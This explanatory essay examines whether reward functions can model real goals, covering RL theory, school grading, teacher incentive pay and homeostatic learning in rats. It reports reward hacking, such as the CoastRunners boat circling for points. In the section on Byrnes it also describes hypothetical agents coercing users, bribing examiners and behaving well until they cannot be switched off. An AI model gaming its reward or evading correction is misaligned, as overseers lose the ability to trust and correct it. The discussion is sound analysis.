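# Why the world rarely scores our actions: critiques of the reward function as a model of real goals

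## What a reward function is, and the claim that every goal is one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise the total of a number called the reward. Researchers have used it to build programs that beat human champions at Go and at a motor-racing game, and developers of chat assistants use it to fit language models to people's preferences. The method comes with the view that pursuing a goal means maximising a number. Critics object that nobody supplies such a number outside games and simulators. People get evaluations that are late, incomplete and sometimes wrong, and a robot gets none until somebody builds a way to judge whether it succeeded.

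The seriousness of the objection depends on what "reward" means in the theory, where the word implies much less than it does in ordinary speech.

### Agent, environment, reward and return

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe every learning problem as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The agent is whatever learns and decides, and the environment is everything else. At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. One step later it receives a new state and a reward, which is always a single number. The reward function is the rule that computes this number from what happened in the step. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and the agent learns by changing its policy to get more reward.

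One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to its base and recharge. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever the battery dies and somebody has to rescue it, so one rescue cancels out three cans. The −3 is only an illustration, but anyone who deployed such a robot would have to choose a number.

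What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of its rewards over time. Some tasks never end, and an endless sum can be infinite, so the usual definition counts later rewards for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, Rₜ₊₁ is the next reward, and γ (gamma), the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. An exercise in the chapter sets γ at 0.5 and gives the agent rewards of −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2, after which the task ends. The return at the start is −1 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.375 + 0.125 = 2, compared with a plain sum of 12. If γ were 0, only the first reward would count, so the same sequence would be worth −1, and an agent that could do nothing for a reward of 0 would do nothing. The discount rate is therefore part of the goal, and somebody has to choose it too.

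A reward function can look right and still encode the wrong task. In another exercise, a designer gives a maze-running robot +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and then finds that the robot is not improving. Escaping after ten steps and escaping after ten thousand both return 1, so the robot has no incentive to escape sooner. The more common choice, −1 for every step spent in the maze, gives quicker escapes a higher return.

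### The reward hypothesis

Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis is that every goal or purpose can be understood perfectly well as an attempt to maximize the expected total over time of a "received scalar signal", the reward. "Scalar" means a single number, and "expected" means averaged over the play of chance. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out that if he and Sutton are both right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

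David Silver, Sutton and colleagues made a stronger claim in "Reward is enough" (2021). As Bowling and colleagues report it, the thesis is that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. This goes beyond Sutton's hypothesis about what a goal is to explain what abilities are for. An agent would have perception or language, for example, because it helps the agent get reward. One can therefore accept the hypothesis and doubt the thesis. Both are still commonly taught, and Abel and Herrmann present them together in their 2025 University of Edinburgh lecture, *Reinforcement Learning*.

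The hypothesis has two readings, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between them. On the modest reading, a goal has some scoring rule under which an agent with the highest expected total would be doing what the goal requires. Someone could believe this about a goal even if nobody will ever write the rule down. On the ambitious reading, the environment also delivers the score to the agent, step by step, as it learns. The word "received" suggests this reading, though Bowling and colleagues find the word ambiguous. The signal might be part of what the agent observes, the agent might compute it from what it observes, or an outside observer might supply it separately, as when a designer has a goal in mind and wants a machine to pursue it.

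Evidence for the modest reading does little to support the ambitious one. A suitable reward function may exist but be intractable to find, or it may give reward so rarely that a learner never encounters any.

### Not supplied, poor proxy, not expressible

Critics of reward have at least three different complaints, and they do not always say which one they are making.

One problem with modelling real goals as reward functions is that the world does not supply the numerical reward. Daumé (2016), in *Whence your reward function?*, explains that work on games tends to hide this problem because designers build games to be fun, which usually means giving frequent small rewards that point the player in the right direction. Reinforcement learning works well in that setting. He considered the lack of such rewards a bigger obstacle to real-world use than the more familiar worry that a robot cannot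 practise for ten million frames. Riezler (2019), in *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, draws the same contrast for machine translation. The user of an online translation service sees one translation and may react to it, but does not rate the alternatives and seldom writes out a correct version. The feedback that does arrive can be ambiguous, misdirected and sparse.

Another complaint is that even when a reward does arrive, it is a poor proxy. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the goal they care about. Daumé recalls a joke example from an artificial intelligence textbook, in which a vacuum cleaner earns reward for each piece of dirt it picks up and so learns to drop the dirt and pick it up again. He and his colleagues once invented a score for simultaneous interpretation and realised only six months later that there was a very simple way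 to game it, though to his disappointment their models never found it. *Clarifying RL*, a post on the machine-learning blog Interconnects, recommends assuming that every reward function is a slightly wrong version of the behaviour its designer wanted.

The most radical complaint is that some goals cannot be expressed as a reward at all. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list the reward hypothesis among the field's dogmas, though they add that the word is harsher than they intend. They argue that anyone who writes a goal as a reward function accepts certain formal conditions on preferences. One is that any two outcomes can be ranked, so a walk on the beach and a breakfast must be valued on the same scale. They would keep reward as one way to express goals and look for others alongside it.

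Answering one of these complaints does not answer the others. "Put the cup on the shelf" is easy to express as a number, 1 if the cup is there and 0 if it is not, but a robot in a kitchen receives no such number unless something checks the shelf. A video game gives a score at every moment, but the score may have little to do with playing well. It may also be impossible to express a goal as a reward, even when people are available to judge every step. The one logical link between the complaints is that if no reward function expresses a goal exactly, any number someone supplies for it is at best a proxy, though it may be a close one. In practice, the complaints also tend to come up in sequence, because engineers who find no number build one and then have to ask how good it is.

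### Where the number came from in the successes

In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) asks who provided the reward in several of reinforcement learning's famous successes. These successes look like counterexamples to the complaint that the world rarely supplies rewards, since the agent had one to learn from in every case. Mathewson, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes the problem of maximising a given reward from that of obtaining a reward that represents what people want. He thinks his field has spent a great deal of effort on the first problem and not nearly enough on the second.

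The simplest of his cases is Cart Pole, a classic exercise in which the agent pushes a simulated cart left and right to keep a pole upright. The agent gets more reward the longer the pole stays up. People designed the simulated physics, decided that longer is better, and wrote the few lines of code that calculate the reward.

The reward in Go seems to depend less on programmers' choices, because the game already has winners and losers. DeepMind's program AlphaGo received a reward of 0 throughout play, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Mathewson notes, however, that players and rule sets do not fully agree on what counts as a finished, won position. The programmers used the Tromp–Taylor rules, which yield a computable score for any game. Most rule sets agree except in rare cases, so the human contribution to the reward is real but small, and calling the reward a poor proxy would be an exaggeration.

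Human choices played a much larger part in OpenAI's system for Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. Its reward was a weighted mixture of many signals from the game. People who knew the game well picked the signals and weights at the start of the project, and the team says it adjusted them only a handful of times afterwards. When the team tried rewarding only wins and losses, training was about ten times slower and stalled for a while in the middle. The game supplied a clear measure of success, but the engineers did better by adding rewards for behaviour that they thought led to winning, a practice known as reward shaping.

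Sutton and Barto advise against this. They warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them and still lose the game. The reward should specify what the designer wants done and leave the agent to work out how. The Dota experiment shows a drawback of this advice, though it does not refute it. A reward given only for reaching the goal can be too rare to learn from at a reasonable speed. The Dota team could also risk rewarding a mixture of things, because it could still check whether the program won.

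The reward function for Sony AI's Gran Turismo racing agent went through more revision. The agent earned reward for progress around the track and was penalized for leaving it, hitting a wall or losing traction. When progress was the only thing rewarded, the agent learned to sit behind a fast opponent and collect reward without risking a collision, so the team added a reward for overtaking. The team also wanted the agent to respect racing's rules of sportsmanship, which it called important and under-specified. The people watching the cars judged the agent's success, and the reward function was their latest attempt to write down what they had disliked.

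Mathewson concludes from such cases that the rewards came from humans in every reinforcement learning environment he knows of, and he invites correction. His conclusion combines two claims, that people write the rule and that people decide whether the resulting behaviour is any good. The first has at least partial exceptions, since Mathewson himself cites research in which an evolutionary search finds the reward function or the agent generates its own. He answers that people would still be the final judges of whether the behaviour was intelligent or interesting. That is true, but it falls back on the second claim, and it is hard to imagine a finding that would count against that one. He also allows that some reinforcement learning probably happened before humans existed. Still, his survey is persuasive for machines that people build to do things for people.

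Mathewson reports the objection that the labels in supervised learning, where a program learns from examples with the right answers attached, also come mostly from people, and few researchers in that field worry about it. He replies that those researchers now document their datasets more carefully than his own colleagues document their rewards. A better reply is that a reward function, unlike a label attached to an existing example, has to score whatever the agent does, including behaviour that nobody had in mind when writing the function.

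### A boat race that the agent did not finish

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes such behaviour in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal aim, and included the game in a set of tests for racing skill.

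The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to catch them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than it could have by completing the course normally.

Reward hacking means getting a high reward without achieving the intended goal. It is closely related to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once someone makes it a target. The score was presumably a fair guide to how well people raced, as long as they wanted to finish the race. It stopped being a fair guide with the agent, which was trained only to maximize the score.

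CoastRunners is clear evidence that rewards can be poor proxies, but it doesn't support the other two complaints. The game gave a score at every moment, and nothing suggests that a reward function couldn't express the goal of winning a boat race, since a bonus for finishing early and ahead of the field would come close. The researchers caused the problem by using a score made for another purpose because it was readily available. OpenAI concludes more broadly that designers often cannot capture exactly what they want and fall back on "imperfect but easily measured proxies", though it adds that this often works well.

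### What counts as the environment

Defenders of the reward formulation usually reply that critics who say the world gives out no numbers misread the word "environment". Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, including a robot's motors, joints and sensors and an animal's muscles and skeleton. They also treat the reward as external, even if the body computes it internally, as presumably happens in animals, because the reward defines the task and an agent that could rewrite it at will would have no task. So when an engineer writes a reward function and installs it on the robot's own computer, the reward still comes from the environment in the technical sense.

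Reinforcement learning does not assume that nature supplies rewards, so pointing out that nature doesn't is not enough to show an error in the theory. In the textbook's own examples, people supply them. Researchers rewarded a walking robot in proportion to its forward motion, and one might penalise a can-collecting robot when somebody yells at it. Mathewson observes that treating reward as external also lets researchers compare different agents against the same standard, which they cannot do if each agent has its own. Sutton and Barto allow that the framework may not be enough to represent all decision-learning problems usefully, and they set the reader an exercise to look for exceptions.

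But defining where the agent ends and its environment begins doesn't establish that anything in the environment can judge the agent's actions. The can-collecting robot gets a reward of 1 for each empty can. In an office, something has to distinguish empty cans from full ones that people have put down for a moment. If a camera with a trained classifier does this, the classifier's mistakes become part of the robot's goal. A penalty for yelling likewise needs a device that can distinguish anger at the robot from anger at something else, such as a printer. The definition doesn't specify who will build these devices, what they will cost, how long they will take to judge an event or how often they will be right. A textbook can simply stipulate that the agent must not control its own reward, but in a physical machine this becomes an engineering requirement, because a robot with an arm can cover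 its camera.

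## School grades and exam results

A school grade is probably the closest thing to a reinforcement learning reward that most people have received. Somebody else decides it, it is usually a single number or letter, and pupils are supposed to aim for a higher one. The timing is less similar. The textbook's can-collecting robot gets a number after every step, but a pupil may work on an essay for three weeks, wait another two, and get one mark that covers the reading, the argument and the spelling together. *A Century of Grading Research* (Brookhart, Guskey and colleagues, 2016) cites a 1935 study of 443 schools, which found that schools issued between two and twelve grade reports a year.

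The credit assignment problem, a standard difficulty in reinforcement learning, is working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward. A program that learns Go from wins and losses deals with this by playing an enormous number of games. A pupil who takes a final exam only once has to rely on a teacher's explanations or guess which evenings of revision helped.

### How much markers disagree

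The grade also depends on who gives it. In 1912 Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott gave the same two English papers to 200 teachers and analysed the marks of 142 of them. *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* (Brimi, 2011) recounts that the marks for a single paper could differ by 35 or 40 points out of 100. One pupil's own teacher had passed a paper that 22 of the other markers failed. Starch and Elliott repeated this with a geometry paper and a history paper and found even more disagreement, although geometry might seem easier to mark.

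A range makes the disagreement look worse than it is, because it depends only on the highest and lowest marks. Starch and Elliott also reported the probable error, which is the distance from the average within which about half of the marks fall. It was 4.0 and 4.8 points for the two English papers, 7.5 for geometry and 7.7 for history. So roughly half of the English teachers were within five points of the average. That much variation is tolerable for many purposes, but not for a pupil near the pass mark.

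Brimi repeated the experiment in a single American school district, with teachers who had spent two days learning a common scheme for judging writing. Of the 90 who marked the same essay, 73 used a 100-point scale, and their marks still ranged from 50 to 96. The essay argued that abortion should be illegal, and Brimi concedes that the teachers' own opinions may have widened the spread.

Brookhart and colleagues list sixteen studies of this kind, most from before 1940. Three of the sixteen argued that teachers agree better than their critics claim. One of the three, from 1927, had 22 teachers mark 24 arithmetic papers and found an average deviation of 5.1 points. If marks follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a probable error of about 4.3, much the same as Starch and Elliott found for English. The two sides therefore found similar errors but disagreed about how serious they were. Another,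 from 1930, compared each teacher's marks with the average mark for each paper, and found typical correlations of 0.95 in algebra and 0.92 in English. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no such relation.) Teachers can therefore disagree about how many points a paper deserves while largely agreeing about which papers are better.

Agreement about order is more useful to a learner than agreement about points. A pupil whose teacher takes five points off everybody can still find out which of two essays was better. A teacher whose marking changes from month to month is a bigger problem, and Brookhart and colleagues also report evidence of such changes. In a 1925 study, 30 English teachers marked five compositions twice, two months apart, and a fifth of the compositions moved from pass to fail or from fail to pass.

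Starch also tried to separate the causes. He attributed 2.2 points of the total probable error of 5.4 to markers' inability to distinguish work of nearly equal merit, 2.1 to the different weights teachers gave to content, form and other elements, and 1.0 to some teachers being stricter than others. Using more markers would reduce the error from the inability to distinguish, since random errors tend to cancel, but it would not settle whether spelling should count for more than ideas. Averaging the marks of teachers who disagree about that produces a compromise between different goals, which may not match anyone's idea of good writing.

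### What grades predict

A single mark is unreliable, but a school career contains many of them. Averaging independent marks divides the random error by the square root of their number, so if 25 marks each had a probable error of 5 points, their average would have a probable error of 1. This is roughly why *Grading in a Comprehensive and Balanced Assessment System*, by the National Panel on the Future of Assessment Practices, describes individual grading practices as highly variable but grade-point averages as very reliable. However, the average takes years of work to become reliable, so it can't help a student decide what to do on a particular evening.

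Grade averages predict a good deal about a student's later education. Brookhart and colleagues cite research on nearly 20,000 eighth-graders in Chicago, in which grades and attendance predicted high school performance better than test scores did. Among some 164,000 Swedish students, school grades predicted achievement in higher education better than the national aptitude test did. Low grades are also among the most accurate signs that a pupil will drop out.

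School grades predict later academic results too well to be dismissed as arbitrary, but part of the link comes from the grading system itself. Universities award grades too, so one set of teachers' judgements is partly predicting another. A pupil who fails required courses may also be unable to graduate for that reason alone.

It is hard to say what grades measure. Over a century of research, they have correlated at about 0.5 with standardised tests, which means the two share about a quarter of their variation. Much of the rest seems to reflect effort, engagement and persistence. These could be seen as contaminating the grade, and reformers who favour standards-based grading want schools to report work habits separately from achievement. But persistence could also be seen as something schools are supposed to teach and tests leave out. Whether grades are a poor proxy depends on what school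 is for, and teachers disagree about that.

### What a grade does to the person who gets it

In the formal theory, a low reward only gives the agent information about which actions to avoid. A low grade can also discourage a pupil. Brookhart (2026), in *Changes in K-12 Grading Research Since 2016*, describes a natural experiment from Sweden, where municipalities could for a time choose whether to give grades in sixth grade. Alli Klapp compared the seventh-grade results of pupils who had and had not received grades a year earlier. Among pupils of low ability, those who had received them did worse. The difference disappeared once she accounted for the pupils' motivation to improve and how good they thought they were at maths and Swedish, which suggests that the grades had done harm by lowering the pupils' opinion of themselves. Municipalities that chose early grading may have differed in other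 ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

In Ruth Butler's 1988 experiment with fifth- and sixth-graders in Israel, some pupils received written comments on their work, some received grades, and some received both. Comments alone did the most to improve interest and performance. Adding a grade largely removed this advantage, which is evidence against the view that a number is a harmless summary. A grade mostly shows pupils where they stand, without the guidance on what to change that a comment can give.

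Grades do motivate students, however. In a 2025 interview study in Norway and Sweden that Brookhart describes, most upper-secondary students said that they studied more because of grades, though some also used them to decide when they could stop. In an American geometry course, one cohort got 15 percent of its final grade for completing homework, while another cohort with the same teacher was graded only on exams. The cohort that got credit for homework did more of it and also scored higher on the exams. The exam-only rule fits Sutton and Barto's advice to reward the result and leave the method to the learner, but some students graded that way concluded that homework was optional. The students in the two cohorts may also have differed in ways that affected their scores. Still, the comparison parallels the Dota team's experience that learning can be slow when only the final result is rewarded.

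### Paying for the part that someone can measure

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom studied what happens when an employer pays for one part of a job and cannot measure another. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing and to concentrate on the basic skills on the test. The model shows the conditions under which each side would be right.

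A teacher chooses how much effort to put into basic skills, t₁, and into higher-order thinking, t₂. The employer values both but sees only a test score, x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random error. Pay consists of a fixed wage β and a bonus of α for each point:

w = αx + β

Effort has a cost to the teacher, C(t₁, t₂), which covers tiredness and lost time. The teacher increases t₁ until a little more of it would cost as much as the extra bonus it earns. Because t₂ earns no bonus, the teacher supplies only as much of it as he or she would willingly do anyway. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume this amount is above zero because people enjoy some of their work.

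Now suppose the employer raises α. The teacher puts more effort into basic skills. If the two kinds of teaching compete for the same time and energy, this makes each hour of teaching for understanding more costly, and the teacher cuts back on it. The employer wants the bonus that gives the greatest total benefit after subtracting the teacher's costs, including the unpleasantness of uncertain pay. That bonus is

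α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking. The C terms describe how the cost of extra effort on one activity changes as the teacher does more of it or of the other. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of effort on thinking that the teacher gives up for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. The numerator is the gain in basic skills minus the value of the thinking it displaces. If the displaced thinking is worth more, the bonus is negative. The denominator reduces the bonus further when the test is noisy (σ² is the variance of its error) or the teacher dislikes risk (r).

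The formula supports test-based pay when teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking. C₁₂ is then negative, and the employer should pay a larger bonus than if thinking did not matter. Bonuses cause problems when the activities are substitutes. In an extreme case, the teacher cares only about total hours, not how they are divided, so any bonus for the measured activity leads the teacher to spend every hour on it. If the other activity is essential, the best contract is then a fixed wage with no bonus, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting the job, so that one teacher covers basic skills for a bonus and another teaches thinking without one.

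An invented example shows the same thing without calculus. Suppose a teacher has ten hours to split between drill and teaching for understanding. An hour of drill adds 2 points to the class's test score and 1 unit of real learning, while an hour of teaching for understanding adds 1 point and 3 units.

| How the teacher spends ten hours (invented figures) | Test points | Units of learning |
|---|---|---|
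| All drill | 20 | 10 |
| Half and half | 15 | 20 |
| All teaching for understanding | 10 | 30 |

A teacher who maximises the score chooses drill and gets 20 points and 10 units of learning. The alternative gives 10 points and 30 units. Yet the score is a good measure as long as nobody is trying to raise it. If every teacher splits the time equally between the two methods and some teach for longer, each extra hour adds 1.5 points and 2 units on average, and the score tracks learning perfectly. A researcher who checked the test against learning in those schools would approve it, but, as Goodhart's law predicts, the approval would be out of date as soon as teachers had a reason to change the mixture.

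The incentive in this example could be repaired if someone could measure learning directly and reward it as well, at the equivalent of w points per unit. An hour of drill would then be worth 2 + w points and an hour of teaching for understanding 1 + 3w. Raising w would have no effect until it passed 0.5, when the teacher would switch entirely from drill to teaching for understanding. Real teachers would change more gradually, since the tenth hour of drill presumably achieves less than the first.

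The economists' remedy of a fixed wage doesn't carry over to a reinforcement learning agent. A fixed wage works for teachers because they already care somewhat about teaching and will follow reasonable instructions when their pay doesn't give them a reason to do otherwise. A program that learns only from reward has no such motivation, so if every action brings the same reward, it can't learn to prefer one over another. The designer has to add the parts of the job that the reward leaves out, or find some other source of good behaviour.

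### What happened when schools raised the stakes

Teachers can also raise scores without teaching anything. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving her classes answers to the state tests to improve her own performance rating. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched Chicago's public schools for classrooms where scores jumped unexpectedly and the pupils' answer sheets contained suspicious patterns, such as the same run of answers on many sheets. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year, and that the amount of cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. The estimate is a minimum because the method misses subtle cheating.

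*Teacher Incentives* (2010), by Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer, reports a randomised trial in Kenya that fits the multitask model more closely. In 50 of 100 primary schools, teachers could win prizes worth between 21 and 43 percent of a month's salary if their school did well in the district exams. Scores rose on the exams that counted towards the prizes but not on other exams. Teachers did not come to school more often or set more homework, but they held more exam preparation sessions.

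Another randomised trial, in government-run rural primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, had much better results. *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011), by Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman, describes the trial, which offered teachers bonuses based on the average improvement in pupils' scores. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead of the comparison group by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. (The standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores spread around the average.) Pupils in the bonus schools also did better in science and social studies, for which teachers got no bonus, and on both routine questions and those meant to test understanding.

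The Indian trial is a counterexample to the claim that paying for scores always ruins teaching, though it is compatible with the model. Teachers may have had effort to spare, so they could work more on mathematics without working less on everything else, and children who read better can also learn more science. Drill also does less to raise scores on tests that require understanding. It is still hard to predict the effect of a new scheme, because it depends on how far one kind of teaching displaces another, which a ministry cannot look up. Prendergast (1999), reviewing research on incentives in firms, noted that theory predicts little explicit performance pay in complex jobs, where workers have many ways to shift their effort towards whatever earns it.

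### Exam results as a reward for machines

Silver and Sutton (2025), two of the best-known advocates of reinforcement learning, have since proposed exam results as a reward for artificial tutors. Their paper, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argues that AI systems will soon learn mostly from the results of their own actions instead of from human text and opinions. They object to a common form of training in which an expert judges a system's answer before anyone has tried it out, because a system trained this way will struggle to discover strategies that its judges fail to appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure an action's consequences. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward could come from a person who ate the cake and reported that it was good, rather than from an expert who approved the recipe in advance.

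Silver and Sutton respond directly to the complaint that the world does not score actions. They think there will be no shortage of signals, including profit, sales, energy use, pain, climate measurements and exam results. If a user asked for help learning Spanish, for example, the reward could be the user's Spanish exam results.

An exam measures something that happens after the teaching, so a tutor could be rewarded for a method that every expert considered silly. Using exam results is better than having people judge the lesson, but unlike a temperature, an exam result still depends on human judgement. A board chose the syllabus, somebody wrote the questions, and markers with all the habits described above may have read the answers. Exam results also arrive slowly. A student who takes one exam a year for five years generates five rewards, so the tutor would need thousands of students or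 some quicker signal along the way.

Silver and Sutton accept that a single signal would not give users a system they could direct as they pleased, and they sketch a two-level arrangement. At the lower level, an agent learns to maximise a reward computed from grounded signals. A neural network computes this reward as a single number, based on the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. For "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. At the upper level, users report how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts how the network selects or weights the signals. A small amount of human feedback could then steer a large amount of automatic learning. In a footnote, they add that one can also treat the feedback as the agent's only true reward, and the combination of signals as an internal guide that the agent builds to earn it.

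They offer the scheme partly as a safety measure. If a system started to pursue some signal destructively, people would show concern and the reward would change before much harm was done. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other when they notice someone gaming the system, and acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

Steven Byrnes argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that this badly understates the danger. Byrnes researches alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. Like Silver and Sutton, he expects powerful future systems to rely on reinforcement learning. He takes their proposed rewards literally and asks how a very capable agent would maximise them. It could get credit for steps by strapping the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker. Given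 five years to raise a Spanish exam result, it might steal money to pay for tutors and research, or bribe or threaten the person who runs the exam. If the reward includes the user's approval, the agent can force the user to approve.

Byrnes tentatively interprets the two-level scheme, which is described only briefly, as a system that adjusts the weights on perhaps a hundred measurements. If every setting of the weights rewards something dangerous, a clever method of choosing among them doesn't help, and he calls the whole space "a 100-dimensional snake pit". Developers currently deal with bad behaviour by switching the agent off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes agrees that this works well and will keep working for a while, but he argues that it fails with an agent that can foresee the correction and plan around it, for instance by behaving well until nobody can switch it off.

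His argument is strongest on timing. The scheme treats the user's correction as external to the agent, but the user is part of the environment the agent acts in. An agent that gains from a high score under the present reward has a reason to stop the user from changing it, unless the designers have given it a reason not to. Silver and Sutton do not say how they would give it one. His claim that every combination of signals is dangerous is weaker. He supports it with examples and an offer to find the loophole in any reward function someone writes down, which is a fair challenge but not a proof. The claim also concerns agents that can intimidate an examiner, and a tutoring program that can only set exercises does not raise the same worry.

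For a limited tutor, the scheme would fix a defect of school incentives, where a rule tends to stay in place long after teachers have learned to exploit it. A student who passes the exam but cannot order lunch in Madrid can complain, and the network can then put more weight on conversation, which in the invented example would push w above 0.5. For this to work, some available signal has to measure conversation, and the student has to notice the gap while there is still time to close it. Noticing may be the harder part, because someone still learning Spanish is a poor judge of it and may be quite satisfied with a tutor who is pleasant and sets easy exercises. The scheme therefore relies on the student to correct an exam that was meant to supply the judgement the student lacks.

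## Rats and people who supply their own reward

Nobody scores a rat's meals the way a teacher marks a pupil's work. Food has a weight, a taste and a chemical composition, but none of these is a score. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) showed that a rat can reverse its judgement of something without any new experience of it.

In one experiment, a metal lever slid into a rat's chamber with a sound, and then water about three times as salty as the sea squirted into the rat's mouth. Rats find water this salty disgusting. A second lever came before sugar water and a third before nothing. After at least 50 rounds of training, the 12 rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. The researchers then injected them with drugs that mimic the body's response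 to a severe salt shortage, which these rats had never experienced.

The next day the levers appeared again, without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared that day, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the other two levers as before, so the drugs had not simply made them more excitable. Once their salt levels had recovered, the lever lost much of its attraction, although they had not tasted the strong salt water since the day of the test.

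### Why a stored value is not enough

The simplest reinforcement learning programs store a value for each cue and adjust it after every experience:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the stored value of the lever, r is the reward that followed it, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose each squirt of salt water is worth −4, so that after long training V is also about −4. An injection does not itself change V, which can rise only if the rat tastes the salt again in its new condition and likes it. If the taste is now worth +4 and α is 0.2, V goes from −4 to −2.4, −1.12, −0.1 and then 0.7, so the lever becomes attractive only after four tastings, whereas the real rats needed none.

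Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, infer that the rats had remembered that the lever predicted a salty taste, and had stored this separately from how bad the taste had been. But all their memories of intense saltiness were unpleasant, so they also needed some way to work out how valuable it would be to a body short of salt.

A reward function can still account for the rat's behavior if the rat's salt level is part of its state. "Lever, while short of salt" is then a different state from "lever, with plenty of salt", and one function can give them different rewards. But a learner that discovers values by trial and error has no data about a state it has never been in, so at least part of the rule for assigning rewards must have been in the rat already.

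Rats do not always revalue things this well. Robinson and Berridge note that in earlier experiments, salt-depleted rats did not choose actions that would have got them salt until they had tasted it again while depleted. They suggest that a distinctive cue lets rats revalue salt without tasting it again first. Rats therefore seem to use stored values for some decisions and calculate new ones for others.

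### Reward as a return to balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a rule that could do the calculating. Bodies keep variables such as temperature, water and salt within narrow limits, a process that biologists call homeostasis. Each variable has an ideal level, its set point. Homeostatic reinforcement learning defines an animal's drive, D, as its distance from its set points, and reward as the reduction in that distance:

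D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

H is the body's current state, with levels h₁, h₂ and so on. The starred letters are the set points, and K is what a meal or drink adds. The numbers n and m determine how steeply the drive grows with distance from the set points.

Suppose water is the only variable and n and m are both 1, so the drive is the distance between the animal's water level and its set point. The set point is 100, the animal's level is 70, and each drink adds 20.

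| Drink | Level before | Level after | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 90 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Second | 90 | 110 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Third | 110 | 130 | 10 | 30 | −20 |

The three drinks are identical, and only the body has changed. But if drive is plain distance, a first drink from level 50 would also earn 20, even though a thirstier animal should want it more. Keramati and Gutkin therefore make n larger than m and both larger than 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the distance, so a drink earns 1,600 at level 50 and 800 at level 70.

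The rewards in the table add up to zero because the animal finishes as far from its set point as it started. Without discounting, the total always depends only on the first and last distances, so an animal would have no reason to avoid a dangerous detour. Discounting changes this. If Dₜ is the distance at step t, the return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

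The animal cannot change D₀, so it gets the highest return by keeping the discounted sum of later distances as small as possible. With γ at 0.5, an animal that goes straight from a distance of 30 to 0 gets a return of 30. One that goes from 30 to 80 and then to 0 gets −50 + 0.5 × 80 = −10. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that seeking reward and keeping the body stable are the same objective, provided animals discount the future.

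This helps explain why animals act before anything is wrong, which older theories of drive could not do. In one experiment, animals received the same cue each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal, which suggests that they had learned to warm up in advance. A learner that maximises its return can acquire this habit, because a small deviation now prevents a larger one later.

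The theory also avoids circularity. If reward means whatever animals seek, the claim that animals seek reward cannot be wrong. This theory's version can be tested, because physiologists can measure temperature and hydration without watching what an animal chooses.

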